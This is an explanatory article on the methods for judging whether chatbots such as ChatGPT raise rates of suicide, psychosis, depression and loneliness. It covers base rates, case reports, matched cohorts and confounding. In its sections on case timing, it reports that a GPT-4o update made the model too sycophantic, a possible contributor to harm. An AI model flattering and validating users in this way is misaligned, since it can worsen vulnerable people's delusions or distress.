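The expected number of new psychosis cases depends on the ages of ChatGPT's users, because psychosis usually begins young. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study* (Jongsma and colleagues), which covered 17 areas in six countries, found a rate of 44.2 per 100,000 a year at ages 18 to 24 and 5.5 at ages 60 to 64. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that people under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. If half of ChatGPT's users had the younger group's rate and the other half had an assumed rate of 20, the expected count would rise from 319,000 to about 385,000.

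The ages of ChatGPT's users affect the expected number of suicides in two opposing ways. *Suicide and self-harm*, from the health statistics institute IHME, gives the average age of people who died by suicide in 2021 as 47, so a young group of users should have fewer deaths than the same number of older adults. But the global rate of 9 per 100,000 also covers small children, who almost never die by suicide and rarely have a ChatGPT account. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and leaving them out raises the rate to about 12 per 100,000 and the expected count to 144,000.

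Sex matters too, because more than twice as many men as women die by suicide. Chatterji and colleagues found that about 80% of active users had typically masculine first names in the months after ChatGPT's launch, but only 48% did by June 2025. If male and female users died by suicide at the average rates for their sex, that change alone would have cut the expected suicide rate among users from about 11 per 100,000 to about 9. Someone tracking deaths per user over those years might have wrongly credited the drop to safer models.

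Suicide rates also differ between regions. Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) gives WHO rates from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa. The expected count would be 48,000 if all 1.2 billion users lived in the region with the lowest rate, and 138,000 if they all lived in the region with the highest. A proper adjustment would multiply the number of users in each country by that country's rate, but the regional charts in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) show growth relative to July 2023, not numbers of users.

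The same charts show the fastest growth in Africa and Asia, and many poorer countries have weak records of deaths. WHO's *Suicide data* covers 183 countries. Of these, 97 countries, with about 61% of the world's suicides, lack records good enough to use directly, so WHO estimates their rates with models. WHO also reports that officials often record suicides as accidents or as deaths of unknown intent.

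Base rates for psychosis are even less certain. The studies that Jongsma and colleagues pooled ranged from 6.3 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 90.0 in the United States, which would put the expected count between 76,000 and over a million. Some of this variation comes from how researchers looked for cases. Studies based on whole-population registers found much higher rates of several disorders than studies that counted people arriving at a service for the first time. A researcher who counts cases among chatbot users therefore needs a base rate from a study that found its cases in a similar way, because a difference in method could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of chatbots.

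These adjustments change the expected number of suicides by tens of thousands, but each still leaves it far above the few dozen deaths reported in the news.

### Real harm that national statistics would miss

If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, it would cause about 1,080 extra deaths a year. Regulators would recall a car part that killed that many people, but the increase would not be noticeable in national or global death statistics.

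WHO estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, so 1,080 deaths would add about 0.15%. For the same year, IHME estimates 519,000 deaths among men and 227,000 among women, or 746,000 in total. The two estimates differ by 19,000 deaths, which is over 17 times the 1,080 deaths.

Even in a single country with good records, random variation can hide a small effect. If a country has 10,000 suicides a year and a third of its people use chatbots, a 1% rise in the suicide rate among users would add about 33 deaths. Random variation alone typically moves the yearly total by about 100 in either direction (the square root of 10,000). Chatbots would have to raise the rate among users by about 6%, adding 200 deaths, before the change stood out from chance in one year.

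Even if every person in the Americas used a chatbot, nobody could tell a 1% effect on the suicide rate apart from other causes of change. PAHO's *Mortality rate due to suicide*, from WHO's office for the Americas, shows the region's rate at 9.2 per 100,000 in 2021 and rising by 0.95% a year. That yearly rise is about as large as the effect would be, and it began before ChatGPT existed.

Published statistics also arrive late. In July 2026, the international series in Our World in Data's *Reported suicide rates* (2026), which uses death certificates, still ended in 2023. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and reached 500 million weekly users only in March 2025, so most of the use came after the series ends. A flat suicide rate up to 2023 would be weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

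A study of over 12 million people in Ontario, Canada, tracked psychosis diagnoses from 1997 to 2023. HealthDay reports that new cases rose by 60% among people aged 14 to 20 and were stable or fell among those aged 21 to 50. Nearly all of this period was before ChatGPT was released. Daniel Myran, one of the researchers, says in Scimex's *Psychosis rates may be climbing among younger generations* that the causes are unknown, with drug use a leading possibility.

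Ontario's 60% rise over 26 years averages about 1.8% a year. If that trend continued, the rate of new psychosis among teenagers would be about 7% higher in 2026 than in 2022, and someone who compared only those two years could easily blame chatbots for the increase. To find an effect of chatbots, researchers would have to show that the rate rose faster than the earlier trend, ideally in the groups that use chatbots most.

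An unchanged total wouldn't prove that chatbots are harmless either, since they could cause some suicides and prevent as many others.

### Comparing observed with expected cases

Regulators who monitor vaccines and drugs often divide the number of cases they observe by the number they expect. Suppose 10 million people receive a vaccine, and a nerve disorder normally affects 2 people in 100,000 a year. In the six weeks after vaccination, the expected count is 10,000,000 × 2/100,000 × 6/52, or about 23. If doctors report 60 cases, the observed-to-expected ratio is 60/23, or about 2.6. The count would typically vary by only about 5 by chance, so the regulator has good reason to investigate.

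A ratio of 1 means that there are as many cases as the base rate predicts, but only if investigators find all of them. Let R be the true ratio of the risk with the vaccine to the risk without it, and let f be the fraction of cases that anyone reports. Then

observed / expected = f × R

If a vaccine doubles the risk (R = 2) but doctors report only a third of cases (f = 1/3), the ratio of reported to expected cases is 0.67, and the harmful vaccine appears to protect people. Because missing reports lower this ratio, a value well above 1 can still be a warning when reporting is poor. A low ratio is reassuring only if nearly all cases are reported.

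For chatbots, f is tiny and unknown. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), a review of news coverage, found 36 separate cases. Even if all 36 were suicides of ChatGPT users in a single year, the ratio would be only 36/108,000, or 1 in 3,000. The ratio is low mostly because journalists link so few suicides to a chatbot, so it isn't evidence that ChatGPT prevents suicides. The same 36 cases would appear if ChatGPT had no effect and journalists found 1 case in 3,000, or if ChatGPT doubled the risk and they found 1 in 6,000.

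We therefore can't conclude from the news count that a few dozen deaths among a billion users are too few to matter, or that there are so many that chatbots must have caused them.

Tracking the count over time doesn't solve the problem, because f also changes. OpenAI says a court has combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that lawyers plan to file more. Publicity about lawsuits may prompt other families to look through a dead relative's chats, which would increase reported cases even if the risk stayed the same.

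The ratio is also misleading if investigators count only cases connected to chatbots. Nobody could have had a delusion about a chatbot before chatbots existed, so the expected number of such delusions is close to zero and even a few give a very large ratio. But people who would have become psychotic anyway may have delusions about whatever is new. Investigators should count all psychosis among users, whatever the delusions are about.

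### What the existing case counts measure

Four collections of cases are often cited as evidence of how common chatbot harm is.

| Collection | Where researchers looked | Possible harms found |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage | 71 articles | 36 cases |
| Support group's survey | 185 reports that people sent in | All 185, by design |
| Danish hospital records | 53,974 patients | 38 patients |
| Vanderbilt hospital records | 215,712 patients | 28 patients |

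*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* searched Google News for phrases such as "ChatGPT suicide" and screened the first 100 results of each search. The articles it kept appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. Suicide was the outcome in 57% of those with enough detail to classify, and 19 of 21 entries about minors involved a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. The entries count articles rather than people (21 and 35 add up to more than the 36 cases), so a death covered by ten newspapers counts ten times. The figures show that newspapers concentrate on the deaths of young people, but they can't show that young users are more likely to die. Police or medical documents supported only one of 61 entries.

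*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* covers 185 reports submitted through a support group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Four of them, all from relatives or others close to the person, described a death by suicide. ChatGPT appeared in 126 reports and Character.AI, the second most common, in 15. OpenAI says that ChatGPT gets six times as many visits and sessions as the next largest AI app, so ChatGPT may have more reports mostly because it is used more. But Character.AI may not be the next largest app, and its 15 reports could be a lot for how much it is used.

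The hospital studies do have denominators, but dividing by them doesn't necessarily give a rate of harm. The Danish psychiatrists searched 53,974 patients' notes, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found a mention in the notes of 126 patients. In 38 of these, or 0.07% of all patients, chatbot use appeared potentially harmful. Eleven of the 38 cases involved delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders.

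The same notes described 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as for company or to learn about their illness, and 20 who got help with practical tasks. The notes probably undercount constructive uses, because patients have little reason to mention a useful chat to a psychiatrist and doctors have little reason to record it. A psychotic episode is also far more harmful than a good explanation of a diagnosis is helpful, so comparing 38 with 32 doesn't show that harm and benefit were nearly equal.

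In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 of the 215,712 patients who received mental health care (0.013%). Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use, which supports the point that AI can simply be the topic of a delusion.

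The Danish percentage is five times Vanderbilt's, but most of the gap comes from counting different outcomes. For delusions alone, the Danish figure is 11 of 53,974, or 0.02%. Both figures include only cases in which a patient mentioned a chatbot and a clinician recorded it, so the true share could be many times higher. It could also be lower, because clinicians may have been wrong when they noted that a patient's chatbot use seemed harmful. The Danish researchers warn against treating their count as an incidence rate.

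### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI can see conversations that never lead to a hospital visit or a news story. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users at the time, those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

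These are counts of people who showed signs of distress, not of people ChatGPT harmed. They would include someone who was suicidal before opening the app and felt better afterwards.

It is hard to say whether 0.15% a week is high, because national surveys of suicidal thoughts usually cover a whole year. Those surveys find such thoughts in a few percent of adults. OpenAI's weekly figure could correspond to anything from 0.15% of users a year, if the same people showed signs every week, to 7.8%, if different people did in each of the 52 weeks. The survey figures fall within that range, so the two sources are compatible, but the range is so wide that this is a very weak test. OpenAI could narrow the range considerably by publishing the share of users who show such signs at least once in a year.

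OpenAI's weekly figure can also be compared with the rate of suicide attempts. WHO says there may be more than 20 attempts for every adult suicide. Combined with the global suicide rate, that suggests about 180 attempts per 100,000 people a year, or 0.0035% a week. OpenAI's figure is about 40 times that, but many people who express an intention never act on it, so this doesn't mean ChatGPT users are 40 times as likely to attempt suicide.

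The estimate for psychosis needs a different base rate from the 26.6 used earlier, which counts only people who become ill for the first time. People who are already ill can also show signs in a given week. *Reprioritising global mental health* cites estimates that fewer than 1% of people have a psychotic disorder at some point in their lives. If the figure is 0.5% among ChatGPT's users, and one in seven of those people shows signs of illness in a given week, OpenAI would see signs in about 0.07% of users that week even if the chatbot affected nobody.

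The 0.013% reported by Bergson and colleagues is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimates are shares of users or messages, mostly measured by the week. Because these figures measure such different things, their similarity doesn't corroborate either one, though Bergson and colleagues write that theirs "converges" with OpenAI's.

OpenAI also warns that its detection system produces false alarms, as any test for a rare condition does. Suppose that 500 of every million users are suicidal in a given week, and that the system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 400 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The reported share would be 0.14%, close to OpenAI's figure, but fewer than a third of those flagged would be suicidal. A stricter system would produce fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger. OpenAI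 says that its estimates may change substantially as its definitions and methods improve, so a rise or fall from one year to the next might not reflect any change in users.

Suppose someone did link the 1.2 million flagged users to death records. At the general rate of 9 per 100,000, they would expect 108 suicides a year. But people who talk about planning suicide are at much higher risk than the public. If their rate were 50 times as high, an invented figure, 5,400 would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. An investigator who compared 5,400 suicides with 108 would wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had multiplied the risk by 50.

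### Did growth in use produce the rise after GPT-4o?

Counts over time can be more informative than totals if they account for growth in use. Bergson and colleagues report that 24 of their 28 cases appeared in notes written after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. They note that the timing coincides with documented sycophancy in that model, but say their study design cannot establish causation. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the article, also highlights the timing.

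The months after the release made up 57% of the search period, so about 16 of the 28 cases would have fallen after it if use had been constant. But use grew enormously, so we can instead count user-months (one person using ChatGPT for one month) and assume that a recorded case is equally likely in each one.

Digital Watch reports 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, 700 million in August and 800 million in October. CTV News reports 900 million in late February 2026. The table assumes that weekly use grew in a straight line from zero at launch to the March 2025 figure, and then from each reported figure to the next, and stayed at 900 million until the search ended in April 2026.

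| Period | Months | Average weekly users | User-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to GPT-4o's release | 17.4 | 156 million | 2.7 billion |
| GPT-4o's release to March 2025 | 10.6 | 406 million | 4.3 billion |
| April to early October 2025 | 6.2 | 650 million | 4.0 billion |
| Early October 2025 to mid-April 2026 | 6.3 | 863 million | 5.4 billion |

About 84% of the user-months (13.7 billion of 16.4 billion) came after GPT-4o's release. If cases rose only in proportion to use, we would expect 23 or 24 of the 28 cases to come after the release, and Vanderbilt recorded 24.

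The straight line probably overstates early use. Chatterji and colleagues report that daily messages rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2,627 million in June 2025. If messages per user had stayed the same, ChatGPT would have had only about 110 million weekly users in June 2024, compared with over 300 million on the straight line. With that lower starting point, we would expect about 26 cases after the release from growth in use alone. But worldwide numbers may overstate growth in Tennessee, since use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia. If use grew more slowly in Tennessee, the expected number would fall towards 16, and growth would explain less of the rise in cases.

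Some of it may be because clinicians became more likely to ask about chatbots, and to write down the answers, after the news coverage of 2025. The notes also name ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, and for people who used another company's chatbot, there is no obvious reason to compare the periods before and after GPT-4o's release.

These figures do not rule out that GPT-4o raised the risk. If it had doubled the risk per user-month from the day of its release, the share of cases after the release would rise from 84% to 91% on the straight-line figures, or about two more cases out of 28. The count could vary by about that much by chance, so even a doubling of the risk could not be reliably detected from these records.

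The support group's reports have a different pattern. Of the 86 that dated the start of the harm, most placed it between April and September 2025. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* suggests that this may merely reflect growing use, but also notes that OpenAI admitted in April that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. Growing use alone doesn't explain the pattern well, because use kept rising after September while the number of harms reported as starting then did not. The survey's timing could explain the pattern more simply. It opened in August 2025, when problems from that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds, and closed the following February, before many people whose problems began in the winter would have recognised and reported them.

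## Comparing users with similar non-users

Counting cases among chatbot users can't show whether they become ill more often than they would have without the chatbot. A matched cohort study is a more direct test. Researchers find users and non-users who were similar at the start, follow both groups and compare their outcomes. The result depends heavily on how they carry out these steps. In 2026 a team led by the psychiatrist Roy Perlis published two studies of AI use and depression in American adults, with seemingly opposite results.

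### Two studies that seem to disagree

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025 about how often they used AI and how depressed they had been. Depression was measured with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which people rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms, including thoughts of death or self-harm, over the past two weeks. Each rating is from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression and is a common threshold for referring someone for treatment.

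After adjusting for age, gender, income, education, ethnicity and type of area, the researchers found that people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher for depression than people who never used it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.55 to 1.62. The difference is small, about a sixth of the standard deviation of 6.7 points. The heaviest users, who used AI several times a day, scored 0.86 points higher than non-users, a smaller difference than for daily users.

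The survey measured AI use and depression at the same time. Perlis and colleagues write that their results are equally consistent with AI use causing depression, depression leading to AI use, or neither. They also could not rule out an effect of earlier psychiatric illness. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*, said that depressed people tend to overestimate their use of technology, which could produce a correlation even if they used AI no more than anyone else.

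A larger survey would not have solved these problems. University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI about their health had 46% higher odds of screening positive for depression. People ask about their health when they feel unwell, so this link would probably appear even if the answers were harmless.

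The second study, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), used three waves of survey data from June 2024 to January 2025. It compared later depression in people who used AI at least several times a week with later depression in everyone else. The difference was −0.18 PHQ-9 points, slightly in favour of the frequent users, with a confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59. In a passage quoted by HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, the researchers suggest that confounding may explain the earlier association.

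They may be right, but the two studies disagree less than they seem to. The January paper compared daily users with people who never used AI, while the emulated trial's comparison group included occasional users. The January paper's interval starts at 0.55 points and the emulated trial's ends at 0.59, so a true effect between those values would fit both. The emulated trial also used older data, although it came out later. Its last survey was three months before the January paper's study began, and before the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too sycophantic.

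### Planning the trial one would have liked to run

In target trial emulation, researchers first write a plan for the randomised trial they would run if they could, then copy each part of it as closely as their data allow. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults*, a study of Australians aged 70 and over, includes such a plan. One column describes the ideal trial, including who could join, which diets they would eat and what the researchers would measure. The next column describes what the researchers did instead.

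The first step in the plan is to decide who is eligible. The diet researchers excluded people who had dementia at the start, and repeated their analysis without people who already had depressive symptoms or took antidepressants. A study of whether chatbots cause new depression should likewise exclude people who are already depressed, but a study of whether chatbots worsen existing depression needs to include them. If researchers mix the two groups, illness that began before people used the chatbot can look like an effect of it. If the association shrinks when researchers remove everyone who was ill at the start, that is a sign of this problem.

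Each person in both groups then needs a start date. For users, this is the first day of use. Researchers have to assign a date to non-users, ideally so that both groups start in the same months and face the same news, seasons and holidays. Errors here can make a chatbot look protective. Suppose researchers define regular users as people who have used a chatbot for six months, but start counting deaths from the first day. Anyone who died in the first six months would not have qualified as a regular user, so that group will have no deaths in that period. Researchers can detect this mistake by checking whether users have implausibly few early deaths.

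Ideally, a study compares non-users with people who have just started using a chatbot. Some people who are upset by a chatbot soon stop using it, so long-standing users are mostly people who have good experiences with it. The harm may also have happened before the study began. If a woman's PHQ-9 score rises from 5 to 10 in her first month with a chatbot, and she joins a study in her third month and stays at 10, she counts as unharmed. The emulated trial classified people by how often they used AI at baseline, so its frequent users could include many people like her. Researchers who have no new users can at least divide people by how long they have used chatbots and see whether the more recent users fare worse.

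Researchers also have to decide what kind of use counts, and how much. The emulated trial pooled work, school and personal use, so someone who fixed spreadsheets with AI counted the same as someone who confided in it every night. In the January paper, only personal use had a significant association with depression. Even personal use is a broad category, and David Harley of the British Psychological Society told the Science Media Centre that it matters whether people wanted emotional advice, information or help with their writing.

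Pooling different uses of AI can hide associations that point in opposite directions. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, overall frequency of AI use was unrelated to depressive symptoms. But students who used AI to search for information or translate had slightly fewer symptoms than others, and those who used it for writing, programming or companionship had slightly more. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, separates these uses similarly.

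Comparing users with non-users can also miss differences between light and heavy users. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, found that people who had ever used generative AI were about as distressed by psychosis-like experiences as people who never had, but those who used it several times a day were much more distressed. It is still unclear whether the heavy use came before or after the distress.

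### Matching people by their chance of being users

Researchers next record anything that might affect both chatbot use and the outcome, such as past depression, treatment, loneliness, sleep, age and income. They need these details from before the first use, because adjusting for sleep loss or loneliness that the chatbot caused would hide part of the harm. If an estimate falls sharply when researchers adjust for a variable measured after the start date, they may have made this mistake.

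When there are many such variables, few users match a non-user on all of them. Researchers therefore combine the variables into a propensity score, the estimated chance that a person with those characteristics is a user. They can then pair each user with a non-user who has a similar score, or use the scores to weight the non-users so that as a group they resemble the users.

In this invented example, AI has no effect on any of 5,000 people. Those with past depression average 12 on the PHQ-9 and the rest average 5, whether or not they use AI.

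| | Frequent users | Other people | Propensity score | Weight of each other person | Other people after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past depression | 400 | 600 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 400 |
| No past depression | 400 | 3,600 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 400 |

Before weighting, frequent users average 8.5 points and the others average 6.0. This 2.5-point gap exists only because more of the frequent users had been depressed before, not because the chatbot harmed them. Each of the others is then weighted by their propensity score divided by one minus that score, which is 0.40/0.60 for people with past depression. After weighting, half of each group has a history of depression, and both groups average 8.5.

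Comparing users with similar non-users fails when nearly everyone of a certain kind uses AI. If 99% of computing students do, each non-user among them has to stand in for 99 users, and one student's bad fortnight can change the result. A warning sign is that a few non-users have very large weights in the analysis. Researchers can drop people who have no good counterpart, but the result then doesn't apply to those people.

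After matching or weighting, researchers check that the groups are similar. They usually calculate the standardised mean difference for each variable, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A common rule is that no gap should exceed about 0.1, though some researchers accept 0.25. On the PHQ-9, with its standard deviation of 6.7, a gap of 0.1 is about 0.7 points and 0.25 is about 1.7. The looser limit would allow a starting difference in depression larger than the 1.08-point difference in the January paper.

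### Losing people during follow-up

Of the 19,099 people in the emulated trial's baseline survey, only 3,109 (16.3%) returned for follow-up. If the others dropped out for reasons unrelated to AI or their health, the loss made the estimate less precise without biasing it. But people who become seriously depressed may be less likely to answer surveys, and the follow-up couldn't include anyone who had died.

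Suppose that AI makes 5% of frequent users worse by 10 points and has no effect on the rest, so the true average rise is 0.5 points. If the harmed users are a quarter as likely as the others to return to the study, they make up only about 1.3% of those who return, and the study finds an average rise of 0.13 points. Weighting can make the people who return resemble the original sample at baseline, but it can't correct for people leaving because of something that happened later.

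Researchers can check whether dropout may have biased a study by comparing the people who returned for the follow-up with those who didn't. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Living with AI Companions*, a study of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to AI characters. They surveyed 1,182 users, 439 of whom responded again about a year later. Nearly 60% of the original group were no longer active on the website where they had been recruited, which is a fairly benign reason for losing contact. But the heaviest users and people with higher initial well-being were also less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for each person's estimated chance of returning, but acknowledge that this can't remove bias from factors they didn't measure.

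### Checking for hidden confounding

Even well-balanced groups may differ in something nobody measured. Researchers can check for this with a negative control, a comparison in which the chatbot can't have had an effect. For example, they could compare users' and matched non-users' depression scores from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the future users were already more depressed, the matching missed something. Finding no difference is less informative, because a hidden difference might have appeared later.

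Looking at harmless uses of AI can help show whether something other than the chatbot explains an apparent harm. In *Beyond Frequency*, the association with depressive symptoms was slightly stronger for programming help (0.057) than for companionship (0.039). Few people think that getting programming help from AI makes students depressed. Something else about these students, such as pressure from coursework, may explain that association, and if so, it could also explain the association with companionship.

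An E-value measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain an association completely. If RR is the risk of the outcome among users divided by the risk among others,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the January paper, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression. Because about a quarter of the comparison group scored that high, this corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.2 and an E-value of about 1.7. This means a hidden factor could explain the whole association if it were 1.7 times as common among daily users as in the comparison group and multiplied the risk of depression by 1.7. A factor with a weaker link to AI use would need a stronger link to depression, and vice versa.

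Past depression could plausibly be that strong. If it made current depression four times as likely, and 31% of daily users but only 20% of other people had been depressed before, the risk ratio would be 1.2 even if AI had no effect. These percentages are invented, but the survey has no data that would rule them out.

Confounding can also hide harm. In the January paper, 34% of daily users had a household income of at least $100,000, compared with 18% of other people. Richer people tend to be less depressed, so a study that didn't adjust for income might find no difference between the groups even if AI was making its users more depressed.

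### Replika users on Reddit

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied many of these steps to people who used Replika, an AI companion app. The researchers found 3,451 Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", and took each person's first post in a Replika forum as the start date. They collected everything these people posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after that date.

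The researchers used three comparison groups: people in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people in forums about films and cute animals who had not posted about AI assistants. They assigned the last group start dates that followed the same pattern as the Replika users' dates. They matched Replika users with people in these groups by how often they posted, which words they used and how much distress their earlier posts showed. This left 1,984 Replika users with suitable matches.

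Software measured the outcomes by classifying posts by signs of distress. The table shows how much more or less common these signs were among Replika users than in each matched group.

| Sign in posts | Compared with chatbot forums | Compared with voice-assistant forums | Compared with no AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% | +106% | +63% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52% | +28% | +38% |
| Depression | +6% | −5% (unclear) | +15% |
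| Anxiety | +2% (unclear) | −20% | +10% (unclear) |

Replika users also wrote more about other people and about grief. Yuan and colleagues interpret this partly as a benefit, because it may help people work through difficult emotions. They also ran a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. This analysis confirmed the rises in loneliness and suicidal language against all three groups. It also showed a rise in depressive language relative to the voice-assistant group, although the matched comparison had shown no clear difference between the two.

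Matching reduced the largest imbalance between the groups from 0.42 to 0.23. That is within the study's own limit of 0.25 but more than twice the usual limit of about 0.1, so the groups may have differed noticeably before anyone joined a Replika forum.

The start date is also uncertain, because people may use Replika for months before posting about it. Requiring the words "my Replika" selects people who had become attached to the app and leaves out those who tried it and lost interest. The researchers say they analysed people's whole Reddit history, which would include posts in the Replika forums. Loneliness is a natural topic there, and by definition nobody in the Replika group had posted in those forums before the start date. Some of the increase in lonely language may therefore come from people having a new place to talk about loneliness rather than from their becoming lonelier. Repeating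 the analysis without posts from the Replika forums would test this.

Despite these limitations, the rise in suicidal language could still be real. It appeared in comparisons with all three groups and in both analyses, and any users who became too ill to post would have made it look smaller than it was. The finding is a good reason to run a study that follows new Replika users and asks them directly about suicidal thoughts.

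### Measuring distress before and after

Studies that survey the same people more than once can adjust for how distressed they were at the start. The clearest finding so far is that distress often comes before dependence on AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

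In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased that use then felt more isolated. The second result came from a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected used chatbots more later on, but chatbot use did not clearly make people less connected.

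Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that Folk and Dunn also asked about events such as breakups and moving home. Such events could confound the results, since a breakup might make someone both lonelier and more inclined to use a chatbot. But people who had experienced them did not go on to use chatbots more, which makes this explanation less likely. The study lost fewer people than the emulated trial, though fewer than half of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

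A single study can link chatbot support to both better and worse outcomes. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next survey. They also became more socially anxious, and social anxiety predicted more loneliness later. One of the study's statistical models failed to reach a solution, so neither result is firm.

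The year-long study of Character.AI adjusted for well-being at the start and found no clear direct link between how intensively people used the platform at that point and their well-being a year later, although its title says that sustained companionship with AI "predicts" lower well-being. Lower well-being was associated with use at the end of the year, which Zhang and colleagues measured in the same survey as well-being and time spent with other people. The data would fit equally well if people became depressed during the year, stopped seeing friends and turned to a chatbot, or if the chatbot replaced their friends. The study also recruited only people who had used the platform for more than a month, and half of them had used it for over a year.

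### Rare harm inside an average of zero

The emulated trial found no clear average effect on depression. That can be true even if AI seriously harms some people. Suppose 5% of frequent users get worse by 10 points on the PHQ-9 because of AI, and the other 95% don't change. The average rise is

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.5 points

which lies inside the trial's confidence interval of −0.94 to 0.59. A rise of 10 points could take someone from a score of 4, with few symptoms, to 14, well above the threshold for referral. Among a million frequent users, 5% would be 50,000 people.

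| Effect of AI on frequent users | Average change | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone worsens by 1 point | +1.0 | No |
| 10% worsen by 10 points | +1.0 | No |
| 5% worsen by 10 points | +0.5 | Yes |
| 5% worsen by 10 points, 10% improve by 5 | 0 | Yes |
| 60% worsen by 1 point, 40% improve by 1.5 | 0 | Yes |

If the trial's assumptions hold, it counts against the first two possibilities, which is useful because some people fear that AI is making its users in general more depressed. The trial can't exclude the other three possibilities. Perlis and colleagues conclude that AI use is unlikely to increase depressive symptoms "among most US adults", but an average of zero can't establish this by itself, as the last row shows.

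The researchers also used a method called causal forests to look for groups of people who responded differently, and found no significant evidence of any (p = 0.81). This method can only sort people by characteristics that the researchers recorded. If the harm came from long emotional conversations at night, and they recorded only how often people used AI, the method could not have identified those users. Such a group might also have been too small to detect. If 15% of those who returned were frequent users, as at baseline, there were about 466 of them, and a subgroup of 5% would be about 23 people.

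Pooling different uses dilutes harm in the same way. In *Beyond Frequency*, 19.3% of students used AI for chat or companionship. If the same share of frequent users in the emulated trial did so, and only they got worse, by 2.5 points each, the average for all frequent users would rise by just 0.48 points. In a study of companionship users alone, the average would rise by 2.5 points, which is much easier to detect.

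Besides comparing averages, researchers can count the people who get much worse. Suppose 3% of people would get worse by at least 10 points over the study period without AI, but 8% of frequent users do. The averages would differ by about half a point, which is too little for the emulated trial to detect. But among 466 frequent users, 37 would get much worse when the researchers expected 14, and chance would rarely produce so large an excess.

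The emulated trial provides almost no evidence about rarer outcomes such as psychosis. The PHQ-9 has no questions about delusions. Even if it did, at a rate of 26.6 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, the expected number of cases among 466 people followed for six months is 0.06, and it would still be below one if AI multiplied the risk by ten. To detect a doubling of the risk with reasonable confidence, researchers would need to follow about 90,000 users and 90,000 similar non-users for a year. If the risk did double, they would expect about 48 cases among the users and 24 among the non-users.

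The alternative is to study people at much higher risk. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* suggests following adolescents who have had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, for example after a hospital stay. Researchers would ask them often about their chatbot use and symptoms, and record whether they got treatment, since using a chatbot might delay them in seeking help. Because suicidal crises are far more common in this group than among adults in general, a study could find an effect with far fewer people. Its results would apply to adolescents like these, and the effect on an average user might be quite different.

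## Comparing the same person at different times

Matched users and non-users can still differ in ways that nobody measured. Researchers can avoid many of these differences by comparing each person with themselves at another time. A woman's genes, upbringing and long-standing illnesses are the same in April as in March, so they can't explain why she had a crisis in April but not in March.

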